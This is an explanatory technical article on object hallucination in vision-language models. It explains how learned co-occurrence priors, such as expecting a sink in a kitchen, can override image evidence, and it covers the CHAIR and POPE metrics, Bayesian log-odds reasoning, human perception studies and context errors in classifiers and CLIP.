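# When Learned Co-occurrence Priors Override What an Image Shows

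## How vision-language models answer, and how wrongly reported objects are counted

Object hallucination is the error of stating that an object is in an image when it is not. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a photograph of a kitchen in which no sink is visible. Two captioning programs of the time described the picture as "A kitchen with a stove and a sink". Most kitchens have a sink, so a program that had learned only which words go together could have written the same sentence without any picture. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed that, across their test images, the word "kitchen" often came just before a wrongly reported sink.

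Those two programs only wrote captions. The same error now occurs in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text, so they can answer questions as well as describe images. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, still use the example of "sink" following "kitchen" to explain how a learned association can override what the picture shows.

The definition covers only whole objects. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, explicitly set aside wrong colours, counts and positions. Leaving an object out is a different kind of error, and often not an error at all, because a caption is a summary. Errors that meet the definition count equally, whatever their cause. One of the 2018 programs called another animal a cat, which looks like poor recognition, while the sink looks like a guess from the setting,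 and counting errors doesn't separate the two.

### From the picture to the next word

Most vision-language models have three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up in which a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 16 rows of 16 patches, so 256 vectors. Developers usually take an encoder already trained for another purpose. A common choice is CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions.

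The projector is a small network that converts each patch vector into the format the language model uses for words. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first LLaVA model, built from CLIP and an open language model. Its projector was a single matrix W, which turned the image features Z into H = W · Z. Each vector in H had the same length as a word vector.

The language model then receives the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this compactly. With E for the encoder, P for the projector and f for the language model, the probability of an answer a to a question q about an image x is

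p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

where emb(q) stands for the question's word vectors and the semicolon joins the two lists end to end. The parts can differ enormously in size. In the largest system of Lee and colleagues, the encoder has about 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the projector 50 million and the language model 743 billion. Yang and colleagues blame errors like the sink mainly on this kind of imbalance. That may be right, but size alone does not establish it: a large language model could still follow a small encoder faithfully.

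Inside the language model, the sequence passes through many layers. In each layer, every word position can draw on the positions before it, so information from the image patches can reach the words. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the final step, in which the vector at the last position enters the language-modelling head. The head produces a score, called a logit, for every token (word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of these powers.

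Suppose a model has written "A kitchen with a stove and a" and can continue with only three words: "sink" with a logit of 3, "window" with 2 and "clock" with 1. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so "sink" gets a probability of 67%, "window" 24% and "clock" 9%. If the bare wall in the picture lowered the logit of "sink" from 3 to 1, its probability would fall to 21%.

The model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation for the next one. Each new word therefore depends on the image, the question and the words already written. If the model has already written "kitchen", for example, that word affects the logit for "sink" along with the image and the question, and a reader can't tell from the logit alone how much the image contributed.

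Not every current model follows this plan exactly. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring vectors into one, and extra connections that carry features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. Brown and colleagues note that Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch together with the rest of the model. A few models have no encoder and feed lightly processed patches straight into the language model; *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) names Gemma 4 12B Unified and Inkling. These designs change how the image enters the model, but the model still answers by choosing among scored tokens.

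### The stages of training

In pretraining, the language model learns from text and the encoder learns from images, and the two are then joined by training on large collections of images with accompanying text. In instruction tuning, the model is trained further on requests about images, each with a suitable answer. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. This is often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

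Much of the research on hallucination builds on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. It combines a CLIP encoder that takes images at 336 by 336 pixels, a two-layer projector, and the language model Vicuna with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The team trained it on 558,000 image-text pairs and then on 665,000 instruction examples. They added no preference training, so the model is convenient for researchers who want to measure the effect of adding it.

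The image-text pairs in that recipe train the projector, and this training seems to align images with text only fairly roughly. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) repeated the stage with a smaller language model of 1.4 billion parameters and found that 10 to 20% of the pairs gave most of the benefit. They conclude that the stage mainly moves image features into a region the language model can use, and that the model does not learn fine correspondences between pictures and words at this stage.

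Text-only versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote 158,000 instruction examples for the first LLaVA, using human captions and lists of object positions without access to the images. If the writing model added an object because it suited the scene, LLaVA was trained on the mistake as a correct answer. Li and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why some early vision-language models hallucinated more than older and smaller captioners.

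Recent models are trained in more stages. Qwen3-VL's developers first trained the projector alone, then all three parts on about two trillion tokens. They then trained the model on instruction examples with long worked reasoning, had it imitate stronger models, and used reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's own answers when they score well. Training in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) also begins with the projector and ends with reinforcement learning. An experiment that further trains LLaVA-1.5 on preference pairs therefore tests one method on an older model, and its result may not carry over to models with a different final training stage.

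### Two ways of asking

A researcher can ask a model to describe a picture and then check which objects it mentions. Or the researcher can name an object and ask whether it is there. *H-POPE* (2024) calls the first method generative and the second discriminative, which are the usual labels.

When a model describes an image freely, "sink" competes with every other possible next word, and the model's own earlier words are part of the input. A yes/no question already contains the word "sink", and the competing answers are "yes" and "no". A description can also omit an object for brevity, so not mentioning the sink is weaker evidence than answering "no".

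A model's yes-or-no answers about objects can agree closely with its captions. Li and colleagues compared them in two models from 2023. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, while MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned five. Other models may not be as consistent.

### CHAIR: counting in descriptions

The standard measure for descriptions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced along with the kitchen example. It has two versions:

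- CHAIRi = mentioned objects that are absent ÷ all mentioned objects
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one absent object ÷ all captions

The "s" in CHAIRs stands for sentence. Captions in 2018 were one sentence long, so counting sentences was the same as counting captions. Researchers now ask for much longer texts, and "sentence-level" CHAIR usually means the share of whole captions that mention at least one object not in the image. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, asks the model for a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens.

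CHAIR determines which objects are present using MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators have marked objects of 80 kinds. A list of synonyms maps the words of a caption onto those kinds, so that "player" becomes "person", and a special rule keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog. An object counts as present if the annotators marked it or a human caption mentions it. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources. The annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, while people writing captions leave out many plainly visible objects. With either source alone, CHAIR counts some objects as hallucinated even though they are in the image.

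A model writes one caption for each of four photographs. The kitchen caption mentions an oven, a refrigerator and a sink, but the sink is absent. The street caption mentions a car, a bus, a person and a bicycle, all present. The third caption mentions a dog and a couch, both present. The office caption mentions a laptop, a keyboard and a mouse, but only the laptop is present. Three of the 12 mentions are of absent objects, so CHAIRi is 3/12, or 25%. Two of the four captions contain an error, so CHAIRs is 50%. If the model had also reported a window in the kitchen, neither figure would have changed, because windows are not among the 80 kinds of object counted.

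If the same model writes a little more and correctly mentions five further objects, CHAIRi drops to 3/17, about 18%, although the three false reports remain. Yang and colleagues object to CHAIRi partly for this reason, and add that repeated mentions can distort it. CHAIRs has the opposite weakness, because a longer caption offers more chances for at least one error. Li and colleagues found that asking for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" could double a model's CHAIR scores and even change which of two models looked better. Scores are comparable only when the request and the length limit are the same.

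The easiest way to get a good score is to say less. A model that answered every request with "A photograph." would have a CHAIRs of zero. Some papers, among them *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025), therefore also report recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions. If the four photographs contain 20 objects, the original captions, which correctly mention 9 of them, have a recall of 45%.

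### POPE: counting in yes/no answers

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid the dependence on wording and length. It asks "Is there a sink in the image?" and accepts "yes" or "no". Each image gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent ones come from one of three procedures:

- *Random*: any objects that the image does not contain. For the kitchen these might be a kite, a zebra and a train.
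- *Popular*: the objects most frequent in the whole collection that this image lacks, perhaps a person, a car and a cup.
- *Adversarial*: the absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in this image, perhaps a sink, a microwave and a dining table.

*Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes the usual version, which takes 500 images from each of three collections and has 27,000 questions in all. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes the same three procedures, which remain in use.

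The adversarial questions are closest to the kitchen case, and a model that does worse on them than on the random ones is probably relying on the scene. But it may instead favour common objects. The adversarial ranking is based only on how often objects appear together, so an object that is common everywhere, such as a person, ranks high for almost any picture. The popular and adversarial lists can therefore overlap, and a model that favours common objects will do badly on both.

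Two rates summarise the answers. The hit rate is the share of questions about present objects that the model answers with "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the same share for questions about absent objects. Each "yes" to a question about an absent object is an object hallucination. Suppose 100 images yield 300 questions of each kind, and model A answers "yes" to 270 about present objects and 60 about absent ones. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. The table adds three other invented models.

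| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 85% | 55% |
| B, more reluctant | 70% | 5% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Papers often give the same information under other names. Recall on POPE is the hit rate. Li and colleagues (2025) use a "true negative rate", which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, and a "prediction balance offset", which is the share of "yes" answers minus 50 percentage points. Model A's offset is +5.

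The last row of the table follows from the definition. A model hallucinates an object only if it says the object is there, so a model that always answers "no" never hallucinates. It also never reports the objects that are there. The first LLaVA had the opposite habit of answering "yes" to most yes-or-no questions, which its makers attributed to a lack of such questions in its training data.

Model B is harder to judge because it makes a quarter as many false alarms as A but misses three times as many objects that are present. A paper that printed only the false-alarm column could present B as a large improvement. The figures are close to what one would see if B recognised objects no better than A and only required more evidence before answering "yes". Signal detection theory measures these two properties separately, as sensitivity and criterion, but the false-alarm rate alone cannot separate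 them. The yes/no test that Yang and colleagues built has the same limitation because all its questions are about objects that they had removed from the picture. The right answer is always "no", so the model in the last row would get a perfect score.

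## What a co-occurrence prior is and when relying on it is a mistake

A co-occurrence prior is a learned expectation that an object is present because it often appears with the rest of the scene. For example, photographs of kitchens often do include sinks, and a vision-language model can learn this regularity from its training data. The prior can be written as P(O | s), the probability that object O is in the picture given only s, where s is everything in the picture except the places where O would appear.

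Expectations about which objects appear in which scenes can reduce false alarms. *Using the Forest*, a paper on object detection, gives the example of a detector for one kind of object that looks only at small regions of an image and might raise one false alarm in every ten images. A thousand such detectors, each for a different kind of object, would raise 100 false alarms per image. Features of the whole scene can supply a prior probability for each object, so that a detector needs more evidence to report a car in a kitchen than on a street.

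### Combining the scene with the evidence

Let e be what the picture shows at the places where the sink would be. Bayes' rule then gives an exact identity:

log [P(O | e, s) / P(not O | e, s)] = log [P(e | O, s) / P(e | not O, s)] + log [P(O | s) / P(not O | s)]

The log posterior odds equal the log likelihood ratio of the image evidence plus the log prior odds given the scene. The odds are the probability that the object is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how often evidence like e occurs in such scenes when the object is present, divided by how often it occurs when the object is absent. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, so it lowers the odds that the object is present.

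Suppose that 80% of kitchen photographs have a sink in the frame, so the prior odds of a sink are 4 to 1. One photograph is dim and blurred, with no discernible sink. Perhaps 40% of equally poor photographs with a sink look like that, compared with 80% of those without one, so the likelihood ratio for a sink is 1/2. A second photograph is sharp and shows the whole, unbroken worktop. Only 1% of photographs with a sink would look like that, compared with practically all of those without one, so the ratio is about 1/100. The table uses natural logarithms.

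| Kitchen photograph | Log likelihood ratio | Log prior odds | Log posterior odds | Probability of a sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene alone | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Blurred, no sink discernible | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Sharp, unbroken worktop | −4.6 | 1.4 | −3.2 | 4% |

The 80% is an invented figure. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, counted objects in 3,499 hand-labelled photographs and found a sink in 63% of the kitchens. The exact prior matters most when the picture is poor. Using 63% instead of 80% lowers the probability of a sink in the blurred picture to 46%, which changes the better guess from "yes" to "no". For the sharp picture, the probability drops from 4% to 2%, so the better guess is still "no".

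When a model answers a yes/no question, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" equals the model's log odds of "yes" against "no", so a researcher can compare that difference with the right-hand column. The identity specifies only what the answer should be, and doesn't imply that a model computes the two terms separately.

### When "yes" is reasonable and when it is an override

If a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally bad, the best answer is "yes" whenever the log posterior odds are above zero. Given the 80% prior, that makes "yes" the right answer for the blurred kitchen. If a wrong "yes" were three times as bad, the posterior probability of a sink would have to exceed 75% to justify "yes", and the answer should be "no". A model that can choose its own words can do better by writing that there is probably a sink.

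One in three of those reasonable "yes" answers will still be false, and POPE counts each false one as a hallucination. In the sharp kitchen image, by contrast, a "yes" goes against evidence that easily outweighs the prior.

Override, in the sense used here, means giving the prior more weight than the evidence warrants. One can write the log odds of a model's answer as

a · (log likelihood ratio) + b · (log prior odds)

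where the correct weights are a = 1 and b = 1. To answer "yes" about the sharp kitchen, a model must either give the prior more than 3.3 times its proper weight or give the image evidence less than 0.3 of its own. In both cases b is larger than a. A model with correct weights but an exaggerated prior, as if more than 99% of kitchen photographs showed a sink, would give the same answer. That also belongs under override, since the scene again counts for more than it should. A single "yes" can't distinguish these faults.

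A prior can override the image and still produce the right answer. A model that ignored the worktop and reported a sink in every kitchen would be right 80% of the time. Its hallucination rate on ordinary photographs would understate how often it ignored the image.

### Counting which objects go together

Researchers usually estimate co-occurrence from labelled photographs. The simplest measure is conditional frequency, the number of pictures that contain both A and B divided by the number that contain A:

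P(B | A) = C(A and B) / C(A)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares this with how common B is overall:

PMI(A, B) = log [P(A, B) / (P(A) · P(B))] = log P(B | A) − log P(B)

A PMI of zero means that B is equally likely with or without A. In an invented collection of 10,000 photographs, 500 show a stove.

| Object | Photographs with it | Also with a stove | Frequency given a stove | PMI with stove |
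|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 1,000 | 400 | 80% | 2.1 |
| Person | 5,000 | 250 | 50% | 0 |
| Rice cooker | 2 | 2 | 0.4% | 3.0 |

People appear in half of the stove pictures, but also in half of all pictures, so a stove adds no information about whether a person is present. The rice cooker has the highest PMI, although almost no picture with a stove contains one. *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization* uses the same object to distinguish specificity from frequency, since a rice cooker is specific to kitchens but not frequent in them. The prior in the log-odds identity is a conditional frequency, and PMI measures how far the context raises or lowers that frequency from its usual level.

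The rice cooker's score is also based on two photographs. If an annotator had overlooked the stove in one of them, the PMI would be 2.3 instead of 3.0. Real collections contain many objects this rare. Nearly a quarter of Greene's 617 labels occurred only once, so each of those objects looks perfectly tied to the one scene where it appeared. Of the object pairs Greene observed, 8% never appeared apart, but only 9% of those pairs involved objects with more than one instance. Greene therefore included only objects with at least ten instances when listing the most typical objects of each scene.

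*ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pair of objects only if they appear together at least 50 times and at least one of them appears in 20% or more of the pictures containing the other. The minimum count removes chance pairings. But a pair can qualify because the rare object predicts the common one, even if the common one barely predicts the rare one, so it matters which of the two an editor then erases.

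Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, score each absent object by adding up its PMI with every object in the picture, counting negative values and pairs that never occur together as zero. For a baseball scene with a bat, a belt, sunglasses, a person and a chair, the top-scoring absent object is a baseball cap. This scoring avoids a weakness of POPE's adversarial list, which ranks a person high for almost any picture. But it leaves out how common the object is overall, so a high score shows strong association, not necessarily high probability. It also counts overlapping clues separately, so a fork, a knife and a plate each add to the score of a dining table.

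A third method involves no counting. In *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 descriptions of 500 images and asked it to list objects likely to accompany the ones present. GPT-5 may list objects that are plausible but uncommon. Greene makes the same criticism of earlier psychology experiments, giving the example of a sand castle as the expected object on a beach. A sand castle fits the scene, but most beaches don't have one.

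All three methods estimate what is common in some set of photographs or descriptions. A model's priors depend on its own training data, so a high count is a reason to test the model for a prior but doesn't show that it has one.

### Other causes of the same wrong answer

A model can report an absent object or misdescribe a present one for reasons other than a co-occurrence prior. The last column of the table gives a check that would help identify each cause.

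| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence prior | A sink reported in a kitchen that has none | Show the same worktop in a garage: the sink should disappear from the answer |
| Language prior | "Sink" as the next word after "a stove and a" | Withhold the picture: the preference remains |
| Look-alike | A shopping bag reported as a handbag | Move the bag to another scene: the error remains |
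| Presupposing question | "What is the color of the chair?" about a table with no chair | Ask whether there is a chair: the error should become rarer |
| Fixed knowledge about one object | A blue banana described as yellow, or a three-legged dog as having four legs | Change the surroundings: the error remains |

*HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025) expresses some of these influences as probabilities. A language prior favours a hallucinated answer when P(hallucinated answer | question) exceeds P(correct answer | question). What the paper calls an image prior is defined the same way, with the image in place of the question. An image prior is broader than a co-occurrence prior because the image includes both the scene and the evidence about the object. It would also cover mistaking a shopping bag for a handbag because the two look alike. In a long description, the language prior and the co-occurrence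 prior are hard to separate, because the word "kitchen", once written, also makes "sink" more likely.

When one object looks like another, the resemblance affects the likelihood ratio. Khayatan et al. checked their images with a detection program, which gave a shopping bag a score of 0.598 as a "handbag", just under the 0.6 they required to count an object as present. He et al. call errors caused by resemblance similarity hallucinations and distinguish them from co-occurrence hallucinations. Resemblance and co-occurrence can also combine. In a poor image, the same dark shape may be mistaken for a plate when it is on a table and for a car when it is on a street.

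A question that presupposes an object adds information from outside the picture. People rarely ask about the colour of a chair that isn't there, so a listener has some reason to assume there is one. Khayatan and colleagues separated this influence from the scene's by asking about the same absent object twice, once directly and once with its presence taken for granted. All four small open models they tested made more errors on the second form.

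In errors from fixed knowledge, the object is in the picture but the model gets one of its properties wrong, so these are not object hallucinations. Zhou and colleagues use a different frequency here, P(a | o), the share of instances of object o that have attribute a. They then edit the attribute, for instance by giving a squirrel spiky quills. Not every wrong colour comes from fixed knowledge. Park and colleagues describe a model that may call a lemon purple because an eggplant lies next to it, even though purple is not typical of lemons.

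### Scenes, neighbouring objects and parts

An expectation can come from the type of place, another object, or the whole that a part belongs to. For example, an office suggests a laptop, a faucet suggests a sink in both bathrooms and kitchens, and a skateboard suggests wheels.

Zhou and colleagues sort errors in a similar way, but they put the setting and the nearby objects into one category and add another for activities, such as a throw that suggests a glove. Merging setting and nearby objects is practical because a few objects are often enough to identify the place. In Greene's photographs, the most common object of a scene type indicated that type with an average probability of only 0.35, compared with 0.78 for the most common group of five objects. To separate the influence of the setting from that of nearby objects, a researcher would have to show a kitchen without a faucet, or a faucet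 in a room where sinks are unusual.

Expectations about parts are usually much stronger than expectations about whole objects. If 99% of pictured skateboards have visible wheels, the prior odds are 99 to 1, and evidence strong enough to show that a kitchen has no sink may not be enough to show that a skateboard has no wheels. A "yes" about missing wheels is therefore weaker evidence that the prior overrode the image than a "yes" about a missing sink in an equally clear picture. The usual counts of whole objects also cover parts poorly. Greene's labellers, for example, did not label the leg of a chair separately.

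### Occluded objects, blur, a tail and a glove

If a man standing in front of a kitchen worktop hides the place where a sink would be, the picture contains almost no evidence about whether the room has a sink, and the probability that it does remains about 80%. But the question "Is there a sink in the image?" is about the picture, so the answer is "no" if no part of a sink is visible. A model that answers "yes" may have made a reasonable inference about the room and still be wrong about the image. An object that is only partly hidden still counts as being in the image. Greene's labellers drew the full outline of such objects and labelled a chair as a chair even when only its back showed.

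Labelling rules can also create apparent hallucinations. The same labellers left out objects that were visible only through a window or in a mirror, so a model that correctly reported a lamp in a mirror would be scored as having invented it.

When a picture is blurred, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the prior should determine the answer. A model errs here if it is more certain than the evidence warrants. This falls under what He and colleagues call uncertainty hallucination, in which a model gives a speculative answer although the evidence is ambiguous or missing.

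Suppose a picture shows only a cat's tail, sticking out from behind a sofa. "A cat" is a good answer, and it doesn't depend on a co-occurrence prior. The tail is part of the cat, and pictures with such a tail but no cat are rare, so the likelihood ratio is very high. Even if an editor had erased the rest of the animal, the evidence would still support "cat", and the test's label of "absent" would be doubtful. A food bowl on the floor, by contrast, makes a cat likely without showing any part of it.

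When an image shows a baseball player reaching up to catch a ball, the posture makes a glove very likely. If another player blocks the view of that hand, the glove is probably there but out of view, like the sink behind the man. If the hand is visibly bare and the model still reports a glove, the prior has overridden the image. Zhou and colleagues show a related case, an image of a boy with an open, empty glove. The model wrote that the boy was playing baseball and that there was a ball in the glove, slightly compressed from impact.

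### How scenes help and mislead people

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, gave 96 students the name of an object, showed them a drawn scene for 150 milliseconds and then marked one spot with a dot. The students had to say whether the named object had been at that spot. They missed 24.9% of the objects that fitted the scene normally and 45.0% of those that floated in the air, were the wrong size or broke some other expectation, as a fire hydrant in a kitchen does. When the named object was absent, they wrongly said "yes" more often if it suited the scene, like a frying pan in a kitchen, than if it didn't, like a truck.

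These results could mean that people see expected objects better, or only that they are more willing to report them. In the log-odds identity, the scene term is the same for every kitchen, with or without a sink. A person or model that combined the two terms correctly would therefore say "yes" on less evidence (a lower criterion) but would be no better at telling kitchens with sinks from kitchens without them (the same sensitivity, or d'). Biederman and colleagues, however, reported that d' fell from 1.62 for normal objects to 0.54 for objects that broke three expectations.

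That calculation makes d' too low for objects in the wrong kind of scene. The team grouped false alarms by the object at the dot, but on 70% of these trials the name the students had read was likely for the scene, whatever was at the dot. Reluctance to say "fire hydrant" about a kitchen therefore lowered the hits more than the false alarms. *Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (1998) reproduced the advantage for fitting objects with the original method. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters controlled for readiness to say "yes", and also when they used a forced-choice procedure that removed this bias.

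Later evidence points the other way. In two online experiments with 300 people, Spaak, Peelen and de Lange (2023) found that participants perceived objects that fit the scene less well than objects that didn't, both in a timed search for changes and in a discrimination task designed to be free of response bias. The false alarms from 1982 are therefore firmer evidence than the d' values. A kitchen makes people more ready to report a frying pan, but it may not help them see one.

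## Context errors in classifiers, detectors and image-text encoders

An image classifier chooses labels for a picture, and an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels the box. Both make mistakes that depend on what surrounds an object. A language prior can't explain these mistakes, because neither model writes sentences.

A classifier may miss a cow on a beach, where cows are rare, or report one in an empty pasture, where cows are common. Only the pasture error is an object hallucination. In the log-odds identity, both errors come from the scene term, since a beach lowers the odds of a cow and a pasture raises them. But a model can miss many cows on beaches without reporting any in empty pastures, and most experiments on context have measured misses.

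### Experiments from 2018 to 2020

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by an animal's heat or movement, at 10 places in the American Southwest. They then tested it on new pictures from those places and from nine others. It mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from familiar places and 41% of those from new ones, although the mix of species was similar. The new places also differed in lighting and sometimes in the type of camera, so the background may not account for the whole difference. When the team cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate for new places was still more than double that for familiar ones.

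Camera traps also take many pictures with no animal in them, and a classifier that reports a coyote in one of these makes the pasture error. Beery and colleagues included empty pictures in one test, but its error rates of 21% and 41% combine false reports with missed animals and misidentified species.

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in a picture of a living room. A leading detector found the elephant at some positions, missed it at others and once labelled it a chair. Adding the elephant also made the detector miss a cup and a book it had found before and relabel a chair as a couch. Across 29 images, pasting in an object noticeably changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 4.5% when the team counted only positions where the pasted object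 covered none of the original objects, so covering caused much of the effect.

In a few of these errors, the detector reported an object that wasn't there. In one picture it labelled a cow's foot near a television as a remote control, probably because the foot resembles one and remote controls often appear near televisions. Pasting also leaves abrupt edges that ordinary photographs lack, which Rosenfeld and colleagues list as a possible cause of the errors.

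Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, controlled for such traces. They sorted pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and pasted each object onto a background from another picture. The background came from the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. Both versions contain pasted edges, so the difference in accuracy mainly measures how much the classifier depends on a fitting background. This difference was 13 to 22 percentage points for models trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for models trained on the full ImageNet collection. For 87.5% of the objects, the team found at least one background that made a classifier assign the object to the background's class.

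They also erased objects and filled the holes with strips of the surrounding background. They avoided generated content because a generator might have learned to put an insect on a flower. The models trained on nine classes still named the erased object's class in 42 to 46% of these pictures, where guessing would give 11%, so the background alone can point to an absent insect. This is the early test most like the kitchen without a sink, but the classifier had to choose one of the nine classes and might have answered "none" if that had been an option.

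Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, studied objects that usually appear with a particular companion, rather than against a particular background. In their training photographs, skis appeared with a person 2,209 times and without one only 29 times. They measured a standard classifier's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when the classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. For the 20 classes that depended most on a companion, the score was 66.2 when the companion was present and 24.5 when it was not. This gap overstates the typical effect, because these classes were the worst cases and average precision tends to fall when the object is rare in the test set. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), a replication, found similarly large gaps for most of the animal attributes it tested.

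Singh and colleagues described both kinds of error. A model may miss a microwave outdoors, or it may report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave. Their scores mainly measure whether the model recognizes objects such as microwaves and skis when they are present. A false report can lower average precision, but the score doesn't count such reports separately.

### Why training rewards context

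Training a classifier raises the probability it gives to the correct label, and the classifier can learn to use any feature that helps predict that label. The label "skis" doesn't mark which pixels show the skis. If skis are more likely in pictures that contain snow and a person, a classifier that uses those features will label more training pictures correctly than one that ignores them.

The usual training loss is −log p(correct label | image). Its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true label frequencies in the training data, given everything visible. For a yes/no label, these are the posterior probabilities in the log-odds identity, which include the scene's prior. A perfectly trained classifier would therefore use the scene, and would be right to do so on pictures like those in its training data. Errors occur when new pictures have different frequencies, or when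 the model has learned the scene's contribution to the log-odds better than the object's.

The ski counts show that a person's absence can be much stronger evidence than a person's presence. Of the 2,238 training pictures with skis, 98.7% include a person. If half of all pictures without skis also include a person, then seeing a person roughly doubles the odds of skis (0.987/0.5), while seeing no person divides them by about 39 (0.5/0.013). These statistics therefore bias the classifier strongly towards missing skis that lie alone in the snow, but only weakly towards reporting skis next to every person.

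Stoves and sinks show the opposite pattern. In the invented collection of 10,000 photographs used earlier, the presence of a stove multiplies the odds of a sink by 36, while its absence lowers them by only 40%. The risk is therefore mainly that a model reports a sink that isn't there. A pair of objects that causes many misses may cause few hallucinations, so an experiment on skis is weak evidence about sinks.

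The associations seem to come mainly from the data. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured how much accuracy 89 models lost on each class when the usual cues were missing. Across pairs of models, these losses had an average correlation of 0.69, so models of different designs tended to lose accuracy on the same classes.

Changing the training data can make a model rely less on context, but it can also make the model less accurate when the usual context is present. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such pictures rose by 17 points, and it could no longer do much better than chance when shown only the background. It also became less accurate on ordinary pictures. Singh and colleagues deleted every training picture that showed one of the 20 classes with its companion. The score on pictures without the companion rose from 24.5 to 28.4, but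 the score on pictures with it fell from 66.2 to 28.7, partly because so few training pictures were left. A less drastic method, which reserved half of the model's features for learning from the pictures without companions, scored 28.8 without the companion and 66.0 with it.

### Encoders that match images to text

CLIP, the source of the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5, turns a picture into one vector and a caption into another, and scores how similar they are. During training it sees a batch of pictures with their captions. For an image i with its own caption t⁺, the loss is

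−log [exp(S(i, t⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(S(i, t)/τ)]

where S is the similarity, τ is a scaling constant and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. To classify a picture, a researcher compares it with "A photo of a cow", "A photo of a dog" and so on, and takes the best match.

This loss can also lead an encoder to rely on context. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, point out that the other captions in a batch usually describe very different pictures. An encoder that recognises a kitchen can therefore reject captions about beaches and football without detecting whether the kitchen has a sink.

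Wang, Lin and colleagues built the CounterAnimal test from about 13,000 unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal (*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, 2024). Each kind appears against a common background and a less common one. One CLIP model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass. The table gives the average accuracy of several models. In the model names, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are encoders, from smallest to largest, and the second part is the training data.

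| Encoder | Common background | Less common background | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, OpenAI | 86.4% | 73.1% | 13.2 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 |

Wang and colleagues used the model in the first row to select the photographs. They kept only animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds, then used the backgrounds on which it did best and worst. This inflates that model's drop, but the other rows show that different models share the weakness. Larger encoders and more carefully filtered data reduced the drop, but adding data alone did not reliably do so.

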